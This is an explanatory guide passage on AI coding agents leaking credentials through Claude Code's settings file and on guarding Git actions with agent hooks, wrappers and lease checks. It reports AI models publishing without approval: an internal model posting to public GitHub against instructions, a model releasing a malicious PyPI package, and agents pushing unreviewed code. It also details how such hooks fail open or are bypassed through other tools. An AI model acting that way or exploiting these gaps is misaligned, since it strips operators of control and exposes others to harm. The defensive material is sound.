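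More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys for the database service Supabase. The secrets also included 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but iTnews reports that 63 organisations were also affected. One had exposed the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

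The larger figure in the news reports, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, comes from a wider search. Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. These contained another 1,160 secrets, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). InfoQ says the narrower search found 1,122 secrets, but that is the number of files, and the correct count is 1,379 secrets. The total of 2,539 already includes those 1,379, so the two should not be added together, as menow.fr's *Claude Code* warns.

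Apiiro also reports 1,105 repositories. This appears to be the number that contained the 1,122 files, with a few repositories holding more than one copy. If so, Apiiro found secrets in the other 889 or so repositories only in the additional places.

Apiiro judged the secrets by their format and context and did not test whether they worked, so some may have been expired or dummy values. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such leaks, but another firm's count, described below, supports the main finding.

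### Why the ignore rule did not stop it

Git has lists of files to leave out of commits. One, `.gitignore`, is part of the project and is copied with every clone. Another is personal and applies to all of a user's repositories on one computer. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Claude Code adds its settings file to the personal list the first time it writes the file in a Git repository, but never adds it to the project's `.gitignore`.

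Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro on where this protection fails: a folder that later becomes a repository, a clone on another machine, and a file that someone has already committed. Suppose a student using Claude Code starts a project in a plain folder and approves a command containing a database password. Claude Code does not add the ignore rule because the folder is not a repository yet. When the student runs `git init` and `git add .` a week later, Git stages the settings file that contains the password.

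A line in the project's `.gitignore` would have prevented this, but only if it was added before anyone committed the file, because Git applies ignore rules only to untracked files. Once the file is tracked, each newly approved command changes it, and the next `git add .` stages the change.

In 539 of the 1,105 repositories, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Apiiro infers that Claude itself often commits the file. This is plausible because an agent that runs `git add .` stages everything that Git doesn't ignore. But the co-author label shows only that Claude Code had a part in the commit. The user may have asked it to commit everything, and the commit may have changed a line other than the one with the secret. Users can also turn the label off, so the true number could be higher than 539.

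The leaks often lasted for months. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

### Why scanners missed many of the passwords

Many teams use secret scanners, programs that search code for credentials. Scanners mostly look for long random strings or known formats, such as a provider's key prefix. They can therefore miss a password like `bluebird7` after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`, which Apiiro describes as an ordinary word in an ordinary command line.

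Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215. Together they therefore flagged 907 files, or 81%, but both flagged only 300. Running both flags many more files than running either alone, although a flagged file may hold a second secret that the scanner missed. A scanner could instead look for commands that usually take a password, but it would then have to tell real passwords from placeholders.

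Scanning can also happen before the commit. GitHub (2026) has previewed a tool that lets a coding agent send its changes to GitHub's scanner, but the agent runs the tool only when the user's prompts or instructions call for it.

### Anthropic's response and a second count

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves, and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He advised users to switch from permission rules to auto mode and to turn on secret scanning at their hosting service. A reader pointed out that the same thing could happen when auto mode asks about a sensitive command, and Cherny agreed. Anthropic plans to prototype a check in auto mode and basic secret scanning, but has said these may not solve the problem.

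Users had been reporting the leak since August 2025. A bot closed the first report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. According to Apiiro, Anthropic did not reply to any of the three that followed.

Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code makes Git ignore the file when it creates it. That may be true of some copies, but it doesn't explain the leaked secrets well. GitGuardian, another security company, checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. The gaps in the ignore rule also explain how a file created by Claude Code could end up on GitHub.

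GitGuardian published its own count on 9 November. According to Infobae, that count covers everything pushed to GitHub since January 2025, whereas Apiiro looked at what was still public.

| Count | What it covers | Secrets | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, settings file only | Copies public in early November 2026 | 1,379 in 1,122 files | Not tested |
| Apiiro, wider search | The same, plus older versions, shared settings and transcripts | 2,539 in 1,994 repositories | Not tested |
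| GitGuardian | Pushes from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 did when GitGuardian detected them |

GitGuardian's total is about twelve times Apiiro's larger one. Some of the gap probably comes from repositories that have since been deleted or made private, and some may come from different detection methods. GitGuardian's figure is the better guide to how many secrets have leaked, because deleting a repository does not make its keys safe. The 5,343 working secrets, 17% of the total, are the strongest evidence that the leak included more than old test passwords.

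GitGuardian's monthly count of these leaks fell 92%, from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian said it did not know what had changed and that the question was one for Anthropic. Two developments may have contributed, though the only evidence for either is the timing. Claude Code began moving to auto mode in March, and users who see fewer prompts save fewer rules. A public warning about the same file in late April may also have made some developers more careful.

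### Packages and images

The April warning came from Lakera, an AI security company owned by Check Point. *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes a scanner Lakera built to look for the settings file in npm packages. Publishing a package uploads the contents of a project folder, including the `.claude` folder by default. Git's personal ignore list doesn't affect what npm uploads.

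Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Credentials appeared in 33 of the files, in 30 packages. That is about 8% of the files, much higher than the 1.1% Apiiro found on GitHub. Package authors may use more credentials in their commands, for example to log in to npm, but the two companies also used different methods, and 33 files is a small number.

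In *Claude Codeに情報流出の脆弱性 知らぬ間に認証情報を配布する開発者たち*, 田渕 (2026) reports that the leaked credentials included npm and GitHub tokens. A stolen npm token may let someone publish a new version of the package under the owner's name, which can harm everyone who installs it. 田渕 adds that developers cannot remove the credentials from a package after publishing it and must have new ones issued. Running `npm pack --dry-run` before publishing shows which files npm would upload.

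GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share programs packaged with everything they need to run. One token for the web services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and cleaning up the Git repository would not remove it from any of them.

### Cleaning up

Apiiro advises first replacing every credential the file has ever held, including those in rules the user has since deleted, because older versions of the file remain in the Git history. The user can then delete the rules that contain secrets, run `git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json` to stop tracking the file without deleting it, and add the file to the project's `.gitignore`.

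To prevent new leaks, Apiiro suggests keeping secrets in environment variables, which are named values set outside the program that reads them. The command and the saved rule then contain only a name such as `$DB_PASSWORD`. This also limits the damage if malware reads the settings file on the developer's computer.

Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern that covers every `curl` command stores no token, but it lets the agent send data to any address without asking. UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, collected 18,470 of these settings files from GitHub and found that developers were already giving Claude Code extensive rights to download from the web and to read, write and delete files. Environment variables keep tokens out of these files without widening the agent's permissions, so they are the better first step.

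### Do agents leak more secrets than people?

About 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, twice the rate for GitHub as a whole, according to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl* report, as cited in TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*.

This comparison is based on observed commits, not an experiment, so it can't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. People who use Claude Code may have less experience with Git, or may work more often on new projects where nobody has set up a `.gitignore` yet. They may also build more programs that call AI services, which need keys, and leaks of those keys rose by 81% in 2025. If an agent's commit also has twice as many lines as an average one, it could leak twice as often per commit without leaking more per line.

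Another problem is that an outside company can recognise an agent's commits mainly through labels such as the co-author line. Experienced developers may be more likely to turn the label off, which would leave a less careful group in the sample.

The number of secrets detected per public GitHub commit fell by about 6% in 2025. GitGuardian detected about 29 million new secrets that year, 34% more than the year before, but the number of public commits grew by 43%. Agents could still have raised the rate among their users while the rate among other developers fell. A better test would follow the same developers on similar projects with and without an agent, and count secrets per line as well as per commit.

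The cause of some leaks is easier to trace. Setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to outside services, often tell users to put credentials in a configuration file. GitGuardian found more than 24,000 exposed secrets in such files. Like Claude Code's saved rules, these files give developers a new place to store secrets, and developers may not think to check them before committing.

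### Publication that nobody approved

A push can do harm even if it contains no password, because the owner may not have wanted anyone to see the code yet, or at all. In the web-service case from the previous section, the agent pushed its changes before the developer had checked them. Al Hasan and Biswas list a security breach among the consequences of 101 of their 547 issues, but that category is broader than unapproved publication. A push to the wrong remote could be particularly harmful for a company, because GitGuardian found that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written directly into the code.

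OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious cases in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that an internal OpenAI model posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Anthropic reported that a model in a misconfigured evaluation published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems.

Both cases show that an agent can publish something without its operator's approval, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary coding sessions. OpenAI's involved an internal model, and Anthropic's happened during a test, where the task and permissions can be very different from those of a programmer fixing a bug. The PyPI case also shows why package registries need particular care. A stray commit usually does nothing until someone reads or runs it, but many computers download and run packages automatically.

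An agent can also open a pull request on someone else's project. Even if the request reveals nothing private, the maintainer has to read enough of it to judge it before closing it. Agents save their users time in producing pull requests but don't make them any quicker to review, so the extra work falls on maintainers. In Claude Code, an ask rule for `gh pr create`, the GitHub command that opens a pull request, at least makes the user approve each one first.

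## How does a hook stop an agent's action before it runs?

After an accident, a user may add a line such as "never force-push" to the project's instruction file. The model reads the line and may follow it, but the harness doesn't enforce it. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 38.33% of the episodes involved a violated constraint.

### A force push in Claude Code

Suppose an agent amends a commit that it has already pushed, and the model then requests `git push --force origin main`. The user has prepared for this with an entry in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

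```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "if": "Bash(git *)",
        "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/no-force-push.sh",
        "args": []
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

When the PreToolUse event occurs, Claude Code compares the matcher with the name of the tool. The model runs shell commands through a tool called Bash, so the matcher fits. Claude Code then checks the optional `if` condition, which here requires a Git command. If the model had requested `npm test`, Claude Code would have skipped the script.

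Both checks succeed, so Claude Code starts the script and sends it a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data. The script receives this on its standard input (some fields omitted):

```json
{
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
  "permission_mode": "auto",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "git push --force origin main" }
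}
```

The script looks for a force push and, if it finds one, prints a decision, also in JSON:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
cmd=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command') || exit 2

if grep -Eq 'git push.* (--force|-f)( |$)' <<<"$cmd"; then
  cat <<'EOF'
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
  "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "deny",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "No force pushes. Push to a new branch."}}
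EOF
fi
exit 0
```

The first line of code uses `jq`, a program for reading JSON, to extract the command. `grep` then searches the command for `git push` followed by `--force` or its short form, `-f`. Everything between the two `EOF` markers is the script's output.

Claude Code reads the decision, blocks the command and passes the reason to the model. The model can then try something else, such as `git push origin HEAD:parser-fix`, which uploads the work to a new branch and overwrites nothing. The hook runs again for this call, but the script prints nothing, so the call moves on to the ordinary permission check.

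When a hook blocks an action, the reason it returns should include an acceptable alternative. If the reason is only "denied", the model can't tell what the user objects to and may try another way of overwriting `main`.

A script that searches for text will miss some force pushes and stop some harmless commands:

| Command | What happens | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test && git push --force` | The script denies it | Yes |
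| `git push && rm -f notes.tmp` | The script denies it | No, the `-f` belongs to `rm` |
| `git push origin +main` | The script raises no objection | No, the plus sign also forces the push |
| `git -C ../site push --force` | The script raises no objection | No, `git` and `push` are not next to each other |
| `npm run release`, which force-pushes | Claude Code never starts the script | No, the call contains no Git command |

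A better pattern would fix the middle three rows, but no pattern can fix the last one, because the release script runs Git without another tool call.

The `if` condition is less likely to leave gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each part of a compound command separately, including commands inside substitutions such as `$(...)`. If it can't work out what a command will run, it runs the hook anyway. Anthropic still calls the condition "best-effort" and advises using permission rules for hard limits.

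A deny rule can block force pushes without a script. A hook is more useful when the decision depends on the circumstances, because its script can run Git. The script could permit force pushes to the agent's own branches, or check whether `main` on the remote has commits that the local branch lacks.

### Deny, ask, allow or change

A PreToolUse hook can do more than refuse. Claude Code accepts these answers:

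| Answer | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| `deny` | Stops the call and gives the model the reason |
| `ask` | Shows the user a prompt with the reason |
| `allow` | Skips the prompt, unless a deny or ask rule applies |
| `updatedInput` | Replaces the tool's input, then checks the permission rules against the new version |
| No answer | Continues with the ordinary permission check |

A hook can also return `defer`, which is for programs that run Claude Code non-interactively. It pauses the session at the tool call so the program can collect an answer and resume it later.

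A hook that returns `deny` stops the call even when an allow rule covers it. A hook that returns `allow` doesn't override the user's deny or ask rules, so if a deny rule covers `git push`, the push stays blocked, and if an ask rule covers it, the user still gets a prompt. The user can therefore add restrictions with a hook without the risk that a mistake in it will cancel the deny rules.

PreToolUse hooks run before every tool call, whether or not the call needs permission. Anthropic lists `bypassPermissions` among the modes that a hook's input may contain. A hook can therefore stop a force push even when the user has turned off almost all prompts.

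When a hook returns `ask`, Claude Code normally asks the user, even in auto mode, instead of letting the classifier decide. In a non-interactive run where nobody can answer, Claude Code denies the call and gives the model the reason. A hook that returns `ask` for every push would therefore stop all pushes in an automated pipeline.

When several hooks match a call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the most restrictive decision, in the order `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`. One hook's `deny` doesn't stop the others from running. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs commands and another blocks `rm -rf`. The log will contain the `rm -rf` command even though it never ran. A hook that notifies colleagues about a push would also run even if another hook denied the push, so notifications are better sent after the action runs.

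A hook could also change `--force` to `--force-with-lease`, which makes Git refuse to overwrite remote commits that the local repository has not yet seen. The new input replaces the entire old input, so the script has to copy any fields that should stay the same, such as the time limit. If the model isn't told about the change, it may mistake the result for that of the original command. The hook can prevent this by returning a note in the `additionalContext` field, but denying the command with a clear reason is usually simpler.

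### Exit codes

Every program on a Unix system ends with an exit code, a number that tells the program that started it how things went. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure, with 1 as the usual failure code. Claude Code treats the codes differently:

| Exit code | Effect on a PreToolUse call |
|---|---|
| 0 without output | The hook has no objection, and the permission check follows |
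| 0 with a JSON decision | The decision applies |
| 2 | Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the script's error text |
| 1 or any other code, without JSON | The user sees an error notice, and the call goes ahead to the permission check |

The force-push check is shorter to write with exit code 2, which needs no JSON. The script can print the reason to standard error and end with `exit 2`. This blocks the push even if the script has also printed JSON with an `allow` decision.

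Exit code 1 does not block an action in Claude Code, although any code other than 0 stops the operation in Git's own pre-commit and pre-push hooks. If a team copies one of these Git scripts into Claude Code, the script may find a force push, print "push rejected" and exit with 1, but the push still goes ahead. The user sees an error notice that looks like a successful block.

Anthropic warns that exit code 1 lets the action proceed and tells developers to use code 2 in policy hooks. Letting code 1 pass makes sense for a formatting or logging hook, because a crash there shouldn't stop the agent's work, but the same default applies to a hook that guards the main branch.

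### When the hook itself breaks

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action stops. PreToolUse hooks in Claude Code fail open by default. Since version 2.1.295, a user can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a shell-command or HTTP hook, which makes most failures fail closed:

| What goes wrong | By default | With `"onFailure": "block"` |
|---|---|---|
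| The shell can't find the script | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script crashes with exit code 1 | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script hangs | The call continues after 10 minutes | Claude Code blocks the call after 10 minutes |
| The script prints broken JSON | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| A program inside the script fails, but the script exits with 0 | The call continues | The call continues |
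| The matcher does not fit the tool | The call continues | The call continues |

If a hook breaks and the call continues, it moves on to the ordinary permission check. In auto mode, the classifier would still block a force push by default. In `bypassPermissions` mode, there may be no other local check, so a broken hook is most dangerous there.

A mistyped path is the simplest way for a hook to fail, and the result can depend on the programming language. When the shell can't find a script, it exits with a code such as 127, and the call continues. Python exits with code 2 when it can't open a script file, so a missing Python hook would accidentally block every matching call. Anthropic advises watching for an error notice the first time a new hook runs.

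Users can change the default ten-minute limit for each hook. A script that searches one line of text needs a few seconds at most, and a shorter limit keeps the agent from waiting ten minutes for a check that times out and has no effect.

`onFailure` can't detect an error that the script hides. In the force-push script, `|| exit 2` on the first line of code handles this case. Without it, if `jq` weren't installed, `cmd` would be empty, `grep` would find nothing, and the script would exit with 0, which Claude Code would treat as a successful check. Anthropic's example, which blocks `rm -rf`, has this weakness, although Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` first.

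Two other mistakes can make a hook's denial arrive too late. Claude Code stops reading a hook's output shortly after the script exits, so a denial from a background process has no effect. A hook with the setting `"async": true` can't block anything, because Claude Code doesn't wait for it.

If a hook's matcher doesn't match the name of the tool being used, the hook doesn't run and no error appears. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through the `PowerShell` tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. The matcher `Bash|PowerShell` covers both. Tools from MCP servers also have their own names. If a connected GitHub server offers a tool that changes remote branches, the agent could use it to change `main` without triggering a hook that matches only shell tools.

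A hook on the Read tool has a similar gap. When the user types `@` and a file name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's content without a tool call, so no PreToolUse hook runs. A hook that keeps the model from reading a password file would not stop the file's content from being inserted this way, but a deny rule for reading the file would.

If a hook on `Bash` fails closed, a broken script stops every shell command until someone repairs it. Setting the hook's `if` condition to `Bash(git *)` limits the disruption. A broken script then blocks Git commands and any command that Claude Code can't analyse, but the agent can still run most tests. That much disruption is reasonable for a check that protects other people's commits.

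The most reliable way to find these mistakes is to ask the agent to force-push in a practice repository and see whether the hook stops it. The test is worth repeating with the script renamed, to see whether the hook fails open, meaning it allows the push when it can't find its script.

### The same push in Codex

Codex has a very similar system, in which a PreToolUse hook receives the tool's name and input as JSON, according to OpenAI's *Hooks* in May 2026. Codex also uses the name `Bash` for shell commands, puts the command in `tool_input.command` and accepts the same `deny` answer. Exit code 2 also blocks the call. The force-push script would therefore work unchanged, though its location and the settings that start it would differ.

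If the script denies the push, the model receives the reason. If the script prints nothing, the push still needs approval by default. Just before asking for approval, Codex runs any hooks for the `PermissionRequest` event. These can approve the request, deny it or leave it to the normal approval process. If several hooks answer, a single `deny` refuses the request.

PermissionRequest is mainly useful for answering approval prompts automatically. It doesn't run for commands that need no approval, so it would not stop a harmful edit inside the project folder. It also gives no protection when the user has turned approvals off with `--yolo`. A check that should apply to every call belongs in PreToolUse.

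Claude Code also has a PermissionRequest event, but it ignores exit code 2 there. A script that blocks force pushes with `exit 2` under PreToolUse won't block them if the user moves it to PermissionRequest. To deny a request there, the script has to print a JSON decision in a different format from the one for PreToolUse.

The two tools also differ in ways that matter to anyone who copies a hook from one to the other:

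| | Claude Code | Codex in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that PreToolUse covers | Every call to the shell tool | Simple calls; coverage of a newer mechanism, `unified_exec`, was incomplete |
| File edits | Edit and Write tools | `apply_patch`, which also matches the names Edit and Write |
| External tools | MCP tools | MCP tools, but not web search |
| Answer `ask` | Prompts the user | Not supported; Codex reports an error and continues the call |
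| Changed input | With `allow`, with `ask` or alone | Only with `allow` |

A hook that returns `ask` for a force push therefore works as a check in Claude Code but doesn't stop the push in Codex, at least in the May version. After the error, Codex's sandbox and approval request can still stop the push, but with `--yolo` it would run.

The partial coverage of shell commands is more serious, because a user can't easily tell which mechanism will run a given command. OpenAI calls PreToolUse a guardrail and not a complete enforcement boundary, since the model can often do the same work through another tool. Codex also skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews and trusts it. If a user edits the force-push hook's settings and forgets this step, the hook provides no protection.

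Hooks in Codex became stable on 23 April 2026 with version 0.124.0, according to *v0.124 Hooks Migration Guide* (Vaughan, 2026). Some accounts give 14 May, but Vaughan ties the April date to a specific release and lists the code changes that ended the experimental phase. Users of earlier versions had to turn hooks on themselves, according to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026).

The same article describes a gap that had just been closed. In early April 2026, file edits made through `apply_patch`, Codex's own editing tool, did not trigger PreToolUse or PostToolUse, so a hook meant to protect a file would have missed them.

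OpenAI added hooks that run in the background and hooks that call an MCP tool in Codex version 0.148.0, released on 17 August (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). Version 0.150.0 added an event for interruptions, the twelfth in Codex, and version 0.151.0 let hooks intercept the results of MCP tools. After these changes, Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*) judged that hooks could intercept every meaningful phase of an agent's turn. Hooks may still miss some shell commands within those phases, so the limits on shell coverage need checking in the installed version.

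Aider appears to have no equivalent of PreToolUse. None of its documented Git settings lets a user's script inspect an action the model proposes. This gap matters more for edits, where Aider relies on its automatic commits, than for pushes, which the user normally starts.

### Which kind of hook to use

The force-push hook runs a shell command. Claude Code also has hooks that send the JSON to a web server, call an MCP tool, ask a model a question, or start a subagent, which is a second agent that can read files before it answers.

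| Type | Predictability | Default time limit | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The same code runs every time | 10 minutes | No model call |
| Web server (HTTP) | As predictable as the server's code | 10 minutes | A network request and a server to maintain |
| Model prompt | The answer can vary | 30 seconds | One model call |
| Subagent | The answer can vary, also with what the subagent reads | 60 seconds | Up to 50 turns |

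A shell command is the best choice for checking a force push because the rule is simple, the script usually finishes in a fraction of a second, and a colleague can read it to see what it blocks.

A web server suits a company that wants one set of rules for all its developers, because a change on the server applies to everyone at once. But if the server goes down, all the developers' agents can act without this check, unless the hooks have `"onFailure": "block"`.

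HTTP hooks have a problem similar to the one with exit codes. A web server normally refuses a request with a status such as 403, "Forbidden", but Claude Code treats that status as an error in the check itself and lets the call continue. To block a push, the server has to return a success status and put the `deny` in the response body.

A model prompt can apply a rule that is hard to express as a text pattern, such as "block pushes that the user did not ask for". For this rule, the hook would need to give the model the relevant part of the conversation, because the standard input contains only the tool call and the location of the transcript. Each check adds a model call, which costs little if the hook runs only on pushes but soon becomes expensive if it runs on every shell command. When a prompt hook denies a `PreToolUse` call, Claude Code ends the agent's turn by default. The `continueOnBlock`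 setting instead returns the reason to the agent's model so it can try a corrected action.

A subagent can examine the repository before it decides, for example by checking the files in a commit for customer data. It takes longer and costs more than a single prompt. Anthropic still labels this type of hook experimental and recommends shell commands for production use. A later section covers how often models make the right decision in this role.

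In May 2026, Codex ran only shell-command hooks. It accepted settings for prompt and subagent hooks but skipped them, so a prompt hook copied from Claude Code would have looked installed without checking anything.

### Checks after the action

PostToolUse hooks run after a tool has finished. They receive the result as well as the input, but they can't undo what the tool did. By the time a PostToolUse hook detects `git push --force origin main`, the remote branch has already moved. The hook can only report the push, perhaps soon enough for a colleague to restore the old position.

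In Claude Code, a PostToolUse hook runs after the action has run, so returning `"decision": "block"` only adds the hook's reason to the result that the model sees.

A check that runs after an action can still prevent harm if the action has only local effects. For example, a hook that runs after `git commit` can scan the new commit for passwords before the commit leaves the developer's machine. If the scan finds one, the model or the user can correct the commit before pushing. The check comes too late if the model runs `git commit -m "Fix parser" && git push`, because the harness treats the two commands as one call and runs the hook after both. A PreToolUse hook could reject the combined command and require separate ones.

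A PostToolUse hook can also reveal effects that can't be predicted from the command. If `npm test` deletes tracked files, a hook that runs `git status --porcelain` afterwards will list them as deleted, though it won't list deleted files that Git never tracked.

A hook that checks only the file-editing tools misses changes made through the shell. In some modes, Claude Code can give PostToolUse hooks a list of the files that a shell command changed. Anthropic describes this list as best effort and says not to use it to enforce a policy. The list leaves out files that Git ignores, such as most local password files.

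A hook can also remove secrets from a command's output before the output reaches the model. The model is then less likely to copy a password into a later command, and from there into Claude Code's saved permission rules. The original output may still be in monitoring logs, which record it before the hook runs.

In auto mode, a PostToolUse hook can also send the classifier a short note about a tool's result. The classifier otherwise has no access to tool results. If a hook finds customer data in a new commit, for example, its note could affect the classifier's decision when the model tries to push. The classifier treats the note as unverified, so this is a weaker safeguard than a PreToolUse hook that denies the push.

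Claude Code runs PostToolUse hooks only after a successful call, and a call can fail after doing damage. In `git push --force origin main && npm test`, the push may succeed and the tests fail. Claude Code then counts the whole call as failed and runs hooks for a different event, PostToolUseFailure. To record every force push, a user has to register the hook for both events. Codex runs PostToolUse whether the call succeeds or fails.

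## How do Git wrappers, Git hooks and server rules check the same action?

An agent hook inspects the command in the model's tool call, so it misses a force push that happens inside `npm run release`. Three other checks can catch that push. A wrapper runs in place of the `git` program, a Git hook runs inside Git, and a server rule controls what the remote repository accepts.

### A wrapper around git

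When someone types `git status`, the shell searches the folders listed in the `PATH` variable, in order, and runs the first program named `git` that it finds. A user can save a script named `git` in a separate folder, such as `~/guard/bin`, and put that folder at the front of the list. The shell then runs the script instead and passes it everything after the word `git` as arguments.

Programs normally pass `PATH` on to the programs they start, so when a release script runs `git push --force`, the command goes to the wrapper, even though the harness only received `npm run release`.

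The wrapper first has to find the subcommand, such as `push` or `reset`. It isn't always the first argument, because Git accepts general options before it. In `git -C ../site reset --hard`, the option `-C ../site` makes Git work in another folder, and the subcommand is `reset`. The wrapper then has four possible responses:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refuse | `git push --force` ends with an error message, and Git never starts |
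| Save a snapshot, then run the command | The wrapper stashes uncommitted edits before `git reset --hard` |
| Substitute a safer form | `git clean -fd` becomes `git clean -nd`, which only lists the files it would delete |
| Forward | `git status` goes to the real Git unchanged |

This short wrapper saves uncommitted edits before `git reset --hard` and forwards everything else:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
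real=/usr/bin/git
global=()

while [[ $1 == -* ]]; do
  [[ $1 == -[Cc] ]] && { global+=("$1"); shift; }
  global+=("$1"); shift
done

if [[ $1 == reset && " $* " == *" --hard "* ]]; then
  "$real" "${global[@]}" stash push -m "before reset --hard" || exit 1
fi

exec "$real" "${global[@]}" "$@"
```

The loop collects the general options until it reaches the subcommand. If the command is a hard reset, the script runs `git stash push`, which stores the edits to tracked files in a commit and returns the files to their last committed state. If the stash fails, `|| exit 1` ends the script before the reset. The last line starts the real Git by its full path, so the wrapper doesn't call itself.

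Suppose the user has ten uncommitted lines in `parser.py` and the agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. The wrapper stashes the ten lines, and Git moves the branch back by one commit. The output, which the model also reads, includes the stash's name. The user can get the lines back with `git stash pop`, although they may conflict if the reset changed the same part of the file.

The example wrapper doesn't handle `--git-dir` followed by a path, and it misses `--har`, which Git accepts as short for `--hard`. If the user has defined a Git shortcut such as `git undo` for a hard reset, the wrapper receives only the word `undo`. It also allows `git restore .`, which discards unstaged edits. A program that calls `/usr/bin/git` directly, or changes the repository through a library, bypasses the wrapper.

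The stash is also inside `.git`, so it would not have survived the September accident.

Some developers have published ready-made wrappers. *omamori 0.4.2* describes one that stashes changes before `git reset --hard`, refuses force pushes and `git clean -fd`, and moves the targets of `rm -rf` to the macOS Trash. The wrapper acts only when it finds an environment variable that marks an AI tool, such as `CLAUDECODE=1`, so the user's own commands run as usual. However, an agent's commands also run unchecked in any harness whose variable the wrapper doesn't recognise.

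Version 0.9.8 also applies its rules through agent hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to *omamori 0.9.8*. The agent hook reads the whole shell command and can reject a download piped into a shell, while the wrapper checks the Git commands that a script runs later.

*github-guard 0.1.1* gives its wrapper a separate name, `gg`, and the agent is supposed to type `gg push` instead of `git push`. This needs no change to the order of `PATH`, but an agent that types `git` skips the check. A deny rule for `git` in the harness would prevent that for the model's own commands, although scripts in the project would still call `git` directly.

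A wrapper can fail open or closed, depending on the fault. If the script isn't executable, or its folder is missing from `PATH`, the shell silently runs the next `git` on `PATH`. A syntax error usually stops every Git command, because the script ends before it reaches the real Git. A harness started from a desktop icon may also have a different `PATH` from the terminal. Asking the agent to run `type -a git` shows which program comes first.

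### Why a shell alias is weaker

An alias is text that the shell substitutes for the first word of a command. A user can set `alias git=~/guard/bin/git` to run the wrapper instead of changing `PATH`, and the result looks the same in their own terminal.

A shell alias for `git` works only in a shell that has loaded it. By default, Bash ignores aliases when it runs a script or a single command for another program, and a harness typically runs Bash this way. Some harnesses may load the user's aliases anyway, but the alias then applies only to commands that the model writes itself. When `npm`, `make` or a Python script starts `git`, it normally looks for an executable file and ignores aliases. An executable named `git` at the front of `PATH` works in both cases.

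### What --force-with-lease prevents

A wrapper could also replace `--force` with `--force-with-lease`, which forces the push only if the remote branch is still at its expected position, according to Git's manual. By default, that position comes from `origin/main`, the local record of where `main` was on the remote when the two repositories last exchanged data.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have commit A, which is the latest commit on the remote's `main`. Bob's agent amends A, which creates a new commit, B. Meanwhile, Alice adds commit C on top of A and pushes it. The result now depends on what Bob's agent runs:

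| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `git push` | Git refuses, because B doesn't contain C |
| `git push --force` | `main` moves to B and loses Alice's commit |
| `git push --force-with-lease` | Git refuses, because it expects A and finds C |
| `git fetch`, then `git push --force-with-lease` | `main` moves to B and loses Alice's commit |
| `git fetch`, then the same push with `--force-if-includes` added | Git refuses, because Bob's branch never contained C |

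Atlassian describes a similar case in which a developer's push is refused, and he assumes that his own rebase caused the refusal and forces the push. An agent that has just amended a commit could likewise assume that its change caused the refusal.

The `git fetch` in the fourth row updates `origin/main` to C, which matches the remote branch, so the lease check passes even if nobody has read Alice's commit. An agent could run this fetch because Git's message after a refused push includes "fetch first". An editor can also fetch in the background. McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, reported that Visual Studio Code did so every three minutes by default, which made the option little better than `--force`.

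`--force-if-includes` closes this gap by checking the local branch's reflog. It allows the push only if the latest commit in `origin/main` was part of the local branch at some point. Setting `push.useForceIfIncludes` to `true` turns on the check for every push that uses a lease. A user can instead name the expected commit, as in `--force-with-lease=main:<hash of A>`, so that a background fetch doesn't affect the result. Git's manual still describes every other form of `--force-with-lease` as experimental.

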